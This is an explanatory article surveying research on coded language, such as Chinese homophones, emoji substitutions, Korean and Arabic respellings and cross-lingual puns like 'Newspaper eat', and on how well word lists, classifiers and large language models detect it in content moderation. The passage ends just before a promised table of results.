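# Coded wordplay and cross-lingual double meanings in AI content moderation

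## How automated moderation reads a post, and what makes language coded

Content moderation is deciding whether a post on a website or app stays up, comes down or goes to a person for a closer look. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions, and for written posts it relies mainly on the wording. Some people therefore change their wording. They use a word that sounds like the forbidden one, make a pun that only works across two languages, replace a name with an emoji, or choose a phrase that friends will understand but strangers will take literally. This is called coded language, writing whose intended meaning deliberately differs from its surface meaning. It leads automated moderators both to let harmful posts through, called a miss, and to mark harmless posts as harmful, called a false flag.

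### The path of a post

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) uses the sentence "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim", labeled as not hateful, in a test of a small moderation pipeline. On a large platform, a sentence like this can go through up to four checks.

The cheapest method is a word list, but it misses any spelling of a listed word that nobody has added. The example contains no slur, so it passes the list. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), the company's text models start from keyword lists and look for variations of the listed terms. Other language models then consider the surrounding words, because some terms are hateful in one sentence and harmless in another.

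After the list comes a classifier, a model trained to give a text a label or a risk score. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues took multilingual BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on English texts with the labels "hate" and "non-hate". For each new text it returns a score between 0 and 1, and a routing rule turns the score into an action:

- allow the post if the score is below 0.031;
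- flag it if the score is above 0.80;
- send it to human review otherwise.

The researchers chose these two thresholds by testing pairs of values on 738 English texts. They required the pipeline to allow at most 5% of the hateful texts and flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. The limit on misses is tighter because they consider a miss the worse mistake. Among the pairs that met both limits, they kept the one that sent the fewest texts to review. On those 738 texts, it allowed 4.8% of the hateful ones, flagged 7.3% of the harmless ones and sent 13.4% of all texts to a person. The lower threshold is so low that even a text with a score of 0.04 goes to a reviewer. The upper threshold is the lowest value they tried, and false flags were still under the limit, so a lower value might have saved some reviewing.

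In plain English, the example scored in the middle band and went to review. The same pipeline flagged a Tamil-English version with the same meaning, "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa". The pipeline's labelled training texts and thresholds had both come from English.

The third check, the LLM moderator, is newer. It is a general large language model that receives the platform's written policy with the post and judges whether the post breaks the policy. Staff can change the rule by editing the policy text, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples. However, results depend on the wording of the instructions, a weakness that Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) cite in *Beyond Surface Forms* as a reason to study what goes into the prompt. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues had no such stage in their pipeline, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does. According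 to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses LLMs to remove posts from the review queue when it is sure that they break no rule. This should help posts like the English version of the example.

Human moderators are the last stage. At TikTok, they review posts that the software could not decide on, user reports, appeals, and some videos that have drawn a lot of views. TikTok's specialists also add keywords and detection rules to the earlier stages as they find new kinds of harm.

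The order matters for coded language. An LLM or a person may be able to decode an insult, but if the classifier scores it at 0.02, the post is published and nobody reviews it unless a user reports it or it becomes popular. The Tamil-English sentence, by contrast, scored so high that, under this rule, it would never reach the reviewer who could clear it.

### Counting the errors

Researchers mostly describe a moderation system by its precision, its recall and a combination of the two called F1. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful. The system flags 40 posts, 30 of which are harmful.

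Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a system flags 40 posts and 30 of them are harmful, its precision is 30/40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flags. If there are 50 harmful posts in total, its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the post it scores as most likely to be harmful.

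If ten of the thirty people whose posts the system caught respell the offending word and all ten posts get through, the system flags 30 posts, of which 20 are harmful. Precision falls to 0.67, recall to 0.40 and F1 to 0.50. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, only falls from 97% to 96%, because most posts are harmless and the system still gets nearly all of those right. A system that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

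Real platforms report similar figures. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish data on their moderation, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected what eight of them reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated systems. These figures give an F1 of 0.67, the same as in the invented example before anyone changed a spelling, but with far fewer wrong flags and more misses. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015.

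An error rate also depends on its denominator. In the invented example, the system wrongly flags 10 of 950 harmless posts, about 1%, but a quarter of its flags are wrong. Meta publishes both kinds of number. It reported that it wrongly removed under 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and it repeats that figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). For the same quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so up to about one in ten removals on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram could have been wrong.

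Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues define the miss rate as the share of hateful texts that the pipeline allows, and the false-flag rate as the share of harmless texts that it flags. A text sent to human review counts as neither a miss nor a false flag. A pipeline can therefore lower both error rates by sending more texts to review, so the researchers also report the review rate.

### Tokens and the literal reading

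Before a classifier or an LLM can process a post, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelled one is split into several, down to single characters if necessary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, learned from the contexts in which the token appeared during training. It then adjusts those numbers based on the neighbouring tokens, so the same word is represented differently in different sentences.

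Respelling interferes with the first step, when the model splits text into fragments. Firoozfar and colleagues give the example "coc@!ne". A model associates the normal spelling with drugs, but the symbols break the altered word into fragments such as "coc" and "ne" (the exact split depends on the tokeniser), which have no particular link to drugs. A person barely notices the change because the symbols resemble the letters they replace. Firoozfar and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2019 in which such changes disrupted language software far more than human readers. That work is old, and models trained since then on large amounts of web text have learned many of the popular respellings. New and rare ones are still harder to recognise.

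A familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense is a different problem, because its tokens are intact. In Chinese reviews people write 炒鸡 (*chao ji*, "fried chicken") for 超级 (*chaoji*, "super"), which sounds nearly the same. In a restaurant review, the context that normally helps a model choose between meanings favours the literal one. A classifier whose training texts never used the phrase in its second sense can only read it literally, so it would give a coded insult built the same way the low score of an ordinary remark about food. An LLM may well have learned both senses, but it tends to choose the common one unless something else in the post or the prompt points to the other.

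### Coded, or merely unfamiliar

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of disguised Chinese reviews from Google Maps, defines coded language by two criteria. The writer must hide the meaning intentionally, and must do it through an explicit device, such as swapping sounds, characters or symbols, that the reader has to undo. Harmless writing in dialect, professional jargon or several languages can be just as hard for an outsider to follow, but it relies on knowledge that a community happens to share, and the writer has not disguised anything.

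The expression 里格楞 at first looked like a code because it makes no obvious sense to many Chinese readers, but it is a Beijing dialect term for pulling strings. The two annotators took it off the list of coded expressions because that is its ordinary meaning to people who speak the dialect. They agreed almost perfectly on which reviews contained coded language (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.99), and their recurring disagreements mostly involved regional spellings that resembled deliberate substitutions.

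Like the dialect term, the Tamil-English sentence about Muslims is not coded, but it is hard for a system tuned on English to interpret. It is an example of code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one message, and its Tamil is in Latin letters, as people often type it in informal messages.

A definition based on the writer's intention is hard for software to apply, because intention isn't visible in the text. Two annotators who know the language and the genre can usually infer it. Firoozfar and colleagues instead classify expressions by how a sensitive meaning is hidden and recovered, whether the writer wanted to evade moderation, be polite or signal to friends. That seems more practical for detection. Neither approach determines whether a post breaks a rule, since a threat can be plainly worded and many coded posts are harmless. For example, Wan and colleagues suggest that people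 write bad reviews in code because an open complaint can bring social pressure or retaliation.

### What a reader has to know

Firoozfar and colleagues distinguish eleven classes of encoding mechanism. To decode them, a reader mostly needs four kinds of knowledge.

Sound is the most regular link between a coded phrase and its meaning. A Mandarin speaker who says *chao ji* aloud will hear "super", even though the tones do not quite match. In principle, a program can do the same by using a pronunciation dictionary to look for common phrases that sound similar to a strange one.

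Some coded words require a reader to know two languages. Wan and colleagues found reviewers writing 古德 (*gu de*, literally "old virtue") for the English word "good". A reader needs Mandarin to pronounce the characters and English to recognise the word they sound like.

Meanings set by convention are harder to compute. A group gives an existing word or emoji a new meaning, or settles on a nickname for a person or company, and members learn the link. No rule leads from the sign to the meaning, so a moderator must already have seen the convention, and must learn the new one when the group changes it.

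In the fourth kind, the words are ordinary and keep their ordinary sense, and a listener infers the message from who said them, to whom and on what occasion. The philosopher Paul Grice separated what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it, and Firoozfar and colleagues place roundabout descriptions and hints under that heading. A classifier that receives only the text of a single post has very little to infer from, however well it handles the language.

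Writers also combine these techniques. One reviewer replaced part of the slang phrase *tie hanhan* ("silly") with a hamburger emoji. To decode it, a reader has to name the emoji in Chinese (*hanbao*), recognize the first syllable as the *han* in the slang phrase, and know the phrase. Wan and colleagues classified it under emoji because the emoji is the visible part. On TikTok, where a search for "pornstar" returns no results, Firoozfar and colleagues found a creator who wrote the term as three emoji, each linked to its meaning in a different way.

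### How much is automated, and by what

At TikTok, software makes nearly all removals. IT-Online reported from the company's figures that it took down 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them (97%) automatically, and later restored 8.8 million. In the European Union, Social Media Today reported, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, while its moderation staff for the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. These figures are less informative about wordplay than they seem, because TikTok writes in its California filing that automatic removal applies where violations are most clear-cut, such as nudity and youth safety, and a pun in a comment is much less clear-cut.

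The platforms say less about whether LLMs do this work. TikTok writes that it is "starting to use" them, both for text and for tasks such as pulling factual claims out of a video for people to check. Meta has gone further. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, quoted by Social Media Today, the company wrote that early tests suggested LLMs could outperform its existing machine-learning models or enhance them. Meta (2026) then announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors and move enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, once each had consistently beaten current methods. The announcement does not mention LLMs, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on them. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial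 Times report that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that AI was expected to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

*Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that Meta's new AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can understand regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. Its only example is a fake sporting-goods shop that the software detected from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. The example involves no code words, and Meta gives no miss rate or false-flag rate for coded posts.

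Outsiders cannot easily fill in the missing numbers. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' periodic reports with the individual decisions that platforms must file in a public EU database, and the two often do not match. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but file no decisions as fully automated in the database. X files nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it makes them almost instantly after the post appears. EU rules also require accuracy figures for each of the 24 official languages, which would at least show where classifiers are weak, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all; X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

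The database does not include the text of posts. For example, a European Commission *Statement of reason details* page records a decision on a text post of 18 May 2026, filed as illegal or harmful speech. The platform used automated measures both to detect the violation and to decide on it. Without the post's text, nobody outside the platform can tell from the record whether the wording was plain, coded or misread.

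## Homophones and respellings within one language

Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, or roughly 1,300 counting tones separately, while an educated reader knows several thousand characters. Nearly every character stands for one syllable, so many characters share each common sound, and a writer who wants to hide a word has plenty of substitutes. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, linked every pair of characters that sound alike among the 3,613 in a collection of Chinese posts, ignoring tones and allowing for a few regional accents. This produced 141,683 links, about 39 per character. At that rate, a two-character insult has about 1,500 possible spellings (39 × 39), far more than a word list can usefully hold.

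English writers respell by sound too, as in "krazy kat", but the result is usually not a dictionary word. In Chinese, each substitute is a correctly written character, and two of them together often make a real word. Most people type Mandarin by entering the sound in Latin letters and choosing from suggested characters, so the same swaps also happen by accident. They appear in comments, video captions, and reviews like those Wan and colleagues collected.

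### Decoding one comment

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) studied comments from RedNote, a large Chinese social media platform. One example, 这大厦避风了, literally means "this building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds close to "this idiot has gone crazy" when read aloud in Chinese.

| Written | Sound | Heard as | Sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 这 (this) | zhè | 这 (this) | zhè | none |
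| 大 (big) | dà | 大 (big) | dà | none |
| 厦 (tall building) | shà | 傻 (stupid) | shǎ | tone |
| 避 (avoid) | bì | 逼 (vulgar, second half of the insult) | bī | tone |
| 风 (wind) | fēng | 疯 (mad) | fēng | character only |
| 了 (marks a change) | le | 了 (marks a change) | le | none |

In writing, 大厦避风 (*dasha bifeng*) consists of 大厦, "large building", and 避风, "shelter from the wind". When the phrase is spoken, its second and third syllables together make *shabi*, a vulgar word for an idiot. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the text marks neither grouping.

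A text-only model probably reads 大厦 as a single token. It has learned the word from sentences about towers and offices, and what it has learned reflects the pronunciation only weakly, if at all. Shelter from the wind fits with a building, so the context favours the literal reading, as it does for "fried chicken" in a restaurant review. The sentence also contains no fragment that looks out of place, as "coc@!ne" would.

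Guo and colleagues asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to reason about the comment before judging it, and warned that the text might contain homophones. GPT-4o described the sentence as a general descriptive statement and reported no offensive content formed by homophones. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described the sentence as stating an objective fact about a building.

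Software can add the pronunciation to the input in pinyin, the official romanisation of Mandarin. Without tone marks, the comment becomes *zhe da sha bi feng le*, the same transcription as the insulting sentence. The input then contains *sha* and *bi* side by side, which is also how people type the insult in Latin letters.

### Characters, letters, numerals and mixtures

Guo and colleagues divide these disguises into four kinds, according to what replaces the original characters.

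Most replacements are other Chinese characters. For example, one commenter tells someone that they are like water because after boiling they are still 沸物 (*fèiwù*, "boiling stuff"), which is pronounced the same as 废物, the word for worthless trash.

Latin letters can spell out a word's pinyin, give only the first letter of each syllable (as in "SB" for *shabi*), or imitate the sound loosely.

In Mandarin, a numeral can replace a character that sounds like the number's name. The digit 4 is pronounced *sì*, close to *sǐ* ("to die"), and 3 (*sān*) can stand in for *shǎ* ("stupid"). To decode either, a reader has to ignore the quantity and sound out the number.

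Mixtures combine at least two of these techniques. The phrase 全价4万, "the full price is 40,000", sounds like a phrase meaning "whole family dead". The digit 4 replaces one character and 万 ("ten thousand") replaces another.

Homophones also occur in harmless posts. People write 李姐 ("Miss Li", *lǐ jiě*) for 理解 ("understand", *lǐjiě*) as a joke, and 88 (*bā bā*) for "bye-bye". A rule that flagged every homophone would catch these too.

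How close the sound is matters as much as the kind of replacement. A Mandarin syllable has an opening consonant (the initial), a remainder (the final), and a tone. An exact homophone matches in all three, as *fèiwù* does. A near-homophone differs in at least one, like the two altered tones in the building comment. Near-homophones are more common, according to Guo and colleagues, and harder to detect because software must decide how much difference to accept. The more it accepts, the more harmless words it matches. Ma and colleagues ignore tones and treat five pairs of sounds as equal, such as *n* and *l* or *sh* and *s*, because speakers of some dialects confuse them. With those rules, 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, "troll"). The rules still do not match *san* with *sha*, so they would miss the insult written with a 3.

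LLMs handle some of these differences better than others. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) gave models a word and asked which of four others sounded most like it. Models trained to reason did well when the right answer differed only in tone, because they converted the words to pinyin and compared the parts, but a changed initial often misled them.

### Machine-made disguises

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of LLMs on this problem, used 2,293 offensive and 2,289 harmless sentences from an existing collection of Chinese forum posts. One program replaced about 30% of the characters in each sentence with homophones from a dictionary, for example turning 太贱 (*tài jiàn*, "so despicable") into 肽键 (also *tài jiàn*, "peptide bond"). Another program replaced words with emoji, sometimes by meaning and sometimes by sound.

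The researchers scored models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o scored 0.796 on the plain sentences, 0.727 on the homophone version and 0.754 on the emoji version. English instructions lowered all three scores, and the emoji score fell to 0.621. The score for a word list fell from 0.300 to 0.003.

These scores may overstate the models' understanding, because a model can flag a sentence without decoding it. In one case, GPT-4o correctly called a sentence offensive but explained part of it as a badly worded reference to domestic violence. A person sounding out the same characters understood them as a boast about reporting a woman and insulting her.

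Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, ran a wider test of the same type, with nine LLMs and eight kinds of disguise. They altered only the toxic phrase in each sentence and had people rate the results for readability. The homophone sentences scored 4.2 out of 5. With Chinese instructions, the models caught between 72% and 92% of the plain toxic sentences, but only 39% to 68% of those with homophones. GPT-4o's rate fell from 81% to 49%, and with English instructions it caught 21%.

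Spelling the toxic phrase in full pinyin was a much less effective disguise. GPT-4o detected 89% of those sentences, a higher share than when the phrase was in plain characters. Latin letters may make the phrase stand out in a Chinese sentence.

### Real comments

Guo and colleagues objected that programs like these produce simple, predictable swaps. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains 500 real RedNote comments, half offensive and half harmless, each with a sound-based replacement. Three native speakers labelled them with high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815, which corrects for chance). The researchers had excluded comments that were unclear without context, so the comments a moderator sees are likely to be harder to judge.

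The researchers tested seven models, two of which, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, were trained to work through a problem before answering. The table leaves out the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give F1 for the models that the researchers retested with changed instructions.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, step-by-step prompt | F1, pinyin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
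| o3-mini | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.672 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 0.808 | 0.572 | 0.670 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.795 | 0.588 | 0.662 | 0.616 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.780 | 0.524 | 0.627 | 0.545 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.881 | 0.472 | 0.615 | 0.562 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.436 | 0.597 | 0.533 | 0.651 |

The models' most common error was missing offensive comments. GPT-4o caught 109 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones. Its precision of 0.948 depends on the test's even split between offensive and harmless comments. If only 50 posts in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give about 22 correct flags and 23 wrong ones. Precision on real posts would probably be higher than that, because the harmless comments in this test all contain wordplay and most ordinary posts do not.

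Replacement by other characters was by far the hardest kind. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 on these comments, compared with 0.891 for Latin letters and 0.875 for mixtures. Guo and colleagues had expected mixtures to be exceptionally difficult because a reader has to decode neighbouring signs in different ways. But a stray digit or letter may help a model notice the wordplay, and a sentence made wholly of normal characters has no such clue. The collection has only 29 mixtures and 32 comments with numerals, so a few different classifications would change the scores for those two kinds a lot.

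GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models by late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. Yue and colleagues found that phonetic skill rose steadily with model size across Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and rose again when the models reasoned before answering, so newer systems should do better.

### Why step-by-step prompts made things worse

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it answers lowered F1 for all five models that Guo and colleagues tried it on, though it often improves results on hard problems. GPT-4o missed 157 offensive comments, up from 141, and still wrongly flagged six harmless ones. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 15 harmless comments, down from 38, but missed 132 offensive ones, up from 104.

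The building comment suggests a reason. The model wrote down the sentence's literal meaning, then gave a verdict that fitted that reading. None of its steps considered how the words sounded, so the extra reasoning only reinforced the mistake.

Yet the two models trained in reasoning had the highest F1 scores, and experiments by Yue and colleagues help explain why. They replaced every character they could in common four-character idioms with a homophone and asked models to recover the original. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded 98% of the time, against 66% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that answers directly. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often converted the characters to pinyin first.

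The prompt in that test stated that there was an idiom to find. A moderation prompt usually cannot specify whether a post has a hidden meaning, and a model has little reason to transcribe a sentence that already makes sense. This may be why o3-mini still missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments.

### Adding pinyin

GPT-4o has most of the knowledge it needs to decode a homophone but does not reliably use it. In the idiom test, it wrote the correct pinyin for the altered phrase 99.6% of the time and, given the pinyin, named the right idiom 94.6% of the time. The two steps together should therefore succeed about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946). When asked to go straight from the altered characters to the idiom, it succeeded only 62% of the time. Yue and colleagues conclude that models connect words that sound alike less directly than people do, and that going through pinyin is easier for them.

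Supplying the pinyin does the first step for the model. Guo and colleagues gave the model each comment alongside a pinyin transcription without tones and told it to use both. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.651 and its recall from 0.436 to 0.500, so it still missed half of the offensive comments. It also produced three more false positives. Qwen2.5-32B improved by a similar amount and came close to o3-mini.

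Xiao and colleagues had concluded the opposite a year earlier, writing that pinyin reduced performance across all models, but their scores are mixed. When they added pinyin to the homophone sentences, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions and from 0.709 to 0.719 with English ones. The scores of the three smaller models fell, for example from 0.666 to 0.638 for LLaMA-3-8B.

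Pinyin helped GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, each time. The gains look different partly because the studies use different scores. Converted to macro F1, GPT-4o's result on the RedNote comments rises from 0.683 to 0.717, a gain of 0.034, compared with 0.014 in the earlier study. Respellings in the real comments often change a word's tone, and a toneless transcription removes that difference. The machine-made comments were simpler.

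The smaller models probably did worse because of their training. Xiao and colleagues had trained them further on labelled posts that had not been disguised for the experiment. In such posts a transcription mostly repeats what the characters already show, so this training did little to teach the models to use it. Guo and colleagues used larger models without extra training. Neither study separates the effect of size from that of training, so this explanation is a guess.

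Adding pinyin also lowered GPT-4o's score on the plain sentences, from 0.796 to 0.763 with Chinese instructions. Transcription removes the disguise, but it also erases distinctions between words. Without tones, 打人 ("to beat someone") and 大人 ("grown-up") are both *da ren*. When Xiao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B only the pinyin, with English instructions, it scored 0.637 on both the plain and the disguised sentences, below its 0.677 on the plain sentences in characters. Pinyin therefore works better alongside the original characters than in place of them. It also does little to reveal the insult that uses a 3, because *san* and *sha* are still different in pinyin.

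### Searching by sound

Ma and colleagues built C²TU, a system that does the search outside the language model and uses the model only to check the results. It needs no training and no prompt.

The first stage compares every short stretch of a post with a list of toxic words. A stretch becomes a candidate if it has as many characters as a listed word and each character is linked by sound to the one in the same position. This stage ignores word boundaries, so in the building comment 厦避 would match *shabi* even though it joins the end of one word to the start of another.

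This finds a lot and is mostly wrong. On the homophone sentences from ToxiCloakCN, replacing every candidate restored 78% of the disguised characters, but only about 10% of the replacements were correct. The second stage therefore asks whether the toxic word fits the sentence better than the written one. The system computes

log P(X) − log P(X′)

where P is the probability that a language model gives to a whole sentence, X is the post as written, and X′ is the post with the toxic word put back. If the result is negative, the toxic version is more probable. The system makes the replacement with the most negative result, recalculates the others in the new context, and stops when no negative results remain. Using whole sentences lets the words after the suspicious phrase count as well as those before it.

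The second stage raised precision to 90% and lowered recall to 64%. The system's F1 was 0.700, against 0.160 for GPT-4o with a prompt, when a sentence counted as correct only if every disguised character was restored and no other character was changed. The system ran on Baichuan2-7B, a model from 2023. It did slightly worse with the newer Qwen3.5-7B (0.667), so the gain seems to come mainly from the search.

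The building comment would probably still get through. Restoring *shabi* but leaving 风 ("wind") in place gives an ungrammatical sentence, while the literal version is fluent. The system would also have to restore "mad", an ordinary word that a toxic list may not include. Any check based on fluency is least effective when the disguised sentence reads naturally. C²TU also cannot find an insult missing from its list.

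Another remedy is to train on disguised examples. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, took homophones from the suggestions of Google's typing software and added 7,000 altered sentences to the training data. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on their homophone test rose from 0.653 to 0.876. It also rose from 0.679 to 0.848 on the plain test, so part of the gain is unrelated to homophones. On the ToxiCloakCN homophones, which came from a different dictionary, F1 rose from 0.624 to 0.725.

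*Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a model trained to find harmful chat conversations. Homophones and other respellings barely changed its performance on 500 conversations. Replacing characters with similar-sounding or similar-looking ones raised its F1 by 0.011, and turning half of the content words into pinyin lowered it by 0.001. A whole conversation contains many other clues that a single comment lacks.

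Some homophones become so common that models can learn them as vocabulary. Ma and colleagues note that 辣鸡 (*là jī*, "spicy chicken") now appears on social media more often than 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish"), the word it stands for. Wan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which LLMs often relied on memorised patterns of this type. A model that scores well on popular codes may therefore still miss new ones.

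### Disguise by spelling in other scripts

Chinese writers can also hide a word by its shape, for example by splitting 精 into its two halves, 米青. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o detected 74% of sentences with split characters and 49% of those with homophones. But *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026), a study of an internet slang that uses many such tricks, found visual disguise the hardest for models to decipher. The two results are compatible because split characters can make a sentence look suspicious without revealing its meaning. The same study found that models translated a post better when they had recognised its homophone. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for disguise by shape.

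Korean has an alphabet, Hangul, but groups its letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. Changing one letter changes the whole block, while a Korean reader can still sound it out. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, describe five kinds of disguise:

- similar sounds, as in 열어분 for 여러분 ("everyone"), which has the same pronunciation although the letters fall into different blocks;
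- similar shapes, as in 댕댕이 for 멍멍이 ("doggy");
- other scripts, such as Latin letters for part of a word;
- syllables in the wrong order, or changed spacing;
- added symbols and emoji that leave the words as they were.

The researchers applied two to four of these techniques at once to pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences. After training on plain sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, reached an F1 of 0.951 on plain sentences but only 0.537 on disguised ones, slightly below the 0.568 it scored on disguised sentences before that training. Training on disguised sentences raised its F1 on them to 0.896 without lowering its score on plain ones.

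Another classifier, HateBERT, handled sound-based disguises best of the five kinds, misclassifying 27% of the sentences that contained them. It did worst on changes to syllable order (35%) and added symbols (36%). Since each sentence combined several disguises, these rates do not isolate the effect of any one kind. An alphabet may still make sound-based changes easier to follow, because a respelled Korean syllable usually keeps some of its letters, while a substitute Chinese character may look nothing like the original.

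Native speakers had far less trouble than the models. Lee and colleagues asked three of them to restore 500 disguised sentences and scored the results with chrF, which measures overlap with the originals in short runs of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. The speakers averaged 82. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 53 on restoring the neutral sentences after seeing five examples, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the task scored 36. The trained Qwen2.5 scored only 22 on 144 real reviews from sites such as Google Maps and Agoda, so the Korean rules too produced text that was easier to restore than what people write.

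Writers of Arabic can instead leave out the dots that distinguish some letters. Without them, ب (*b*), ت (*t*) and ث (*th*) look the same. Fluent readers fill in the dots from context, as readers of early Arabic manuscripts often had to. One dotless word may match several normal ones, so software has to list the possible readings and choose the one that fits, much as C²TU does with characters that sound alike.

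## Wordplay that works only across two languages

Most of the Chinese disguises described so far become clear once a reader says them aloud. Decoding wordplay across two languages may also require translation, in which case a reader who knows only one of the languages cannot recover the message.

### Decoding "Newspaper eat"

In Google Maps restaurant reviews, "Newspaper eat" is a complaint about the food. RADII's *Disappointed Chinese Diners Are Writing Google Maps Business Reviews in Secret Codes* traces the phrase to Mandarin.

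| Stage | Form | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What the writer means | 不好吃 (*bù hǎo chī*) | not tasty |
| The same words said quickly | *bào chī* | none yet |
| Characters with that sound | 报吃 (*bào chī*) | newspaper eat |
| Word-for-word English | Newspaper eat | newspaper eat |

In quick speech, the first two syllables merge into *bào*, which keeps the *b* and falling tone of *bù* and the vowel of *hǎo*. The character 报, "newspaper", has the same sound.

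An English reader sees two common words that do not form a sentence, and saying them aloud does not help because the resemblance in sound exists only in Mandarin. A Mandarin speaker who knows no English cannot translate the words. Even someone who speaks both languages has to translate them back into Mandarin word for word, say the result and recognise a common phrase in it. "Ball ball" works the same way, as a translation of 球球 (*qiúqiú*), which sounds the same as 求求, "I beg you".

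The transliteration 古德 (*gu de*) for "good" is simpler because it relies only on sound. Adding pinyin to the input helped GPT-4o with homophones and might also help a model with 古德, but it can't help with "Newspaper eat", which contains no Chinese characters to transcribe.

According to SHIO's *'Newspaper eat'* (2024), a reprint of a Shanghai Daily article, 报 has come to mean "not good" in Chinese online slang, so some readers no longer need to work through every step of the wordplay. A model could learn this meaning as vocabulary, as it can learn that "spicy chicken" means "rubbish".

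Reviewers write this way to get past business owners as much as software. RADII reports that the trend followed a Google update that let businesses hide negative reviews, and that customers often add a five-star rating to help disguise the complaint. One restaurant thanked a customer whose review meant "really nauseating". Kim et al. (2021) documented a similar practice in Korean, including a review that machine translation could not translate and the host's reply to it.

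### Rice bunny

The Chinese characters for "rice bunny", 米兔, mean "rice" and "rabbit", and their pronunciation, *mǐ tù*, sounds like the English phrase "me too". According to The Conversation, the nickname spread on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, in early 2018. On 1 January, Luo Xixi, a former doctoral student living in the United States, published a post accusing her old supervisor in Beijing of harassment. Other women followed with their own accounts. Around 19 January, censors temporarily blocked the campaign's main hashtag, #MeTooInChina, and users switched to #RiceBunnyInChina.

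米兔 sounds like "me too," but someone who speaks only Chinese hears just "rice bunny," and someone who speaks only English and reads that translation misses the sound. Many users wrote a rice bowl emoji and a rabbit emoji instead, so a reader must name the pictures in Chinese to hear the English phrase. *Lepus oryzinus* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that the name can also appear in pinyin as #MiTu, which is close to the original #MeToo.

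A classifier that treated disguise as evidence of harm would have flagged the people reporting harassment.

### Testing models on coded reviews

The most direct measurements come from CodedLang, a dataset of Google Maps reviews that Wan and colleagues assembled. They began with about 668 million reviews of US businesses and kept the roughly 118,000 that contained at least one Chinese character. They read 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand, then searched the rest with a growing dictionary of coded phrases. They also pulled out reviews whose English machine translation contained pinyin, which suggests that the software had trouble translating them. The final dataset has 7,744 labelled reviews, 900 of them coded, a far higher share than in ordinary reviews.

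The researchers sorted the coded phrases into seven classes and asked models to name the classes present in each review. The table below gives F1 scores for three models from 2025. The counts add up to more than 900 because one review can contain several classes.

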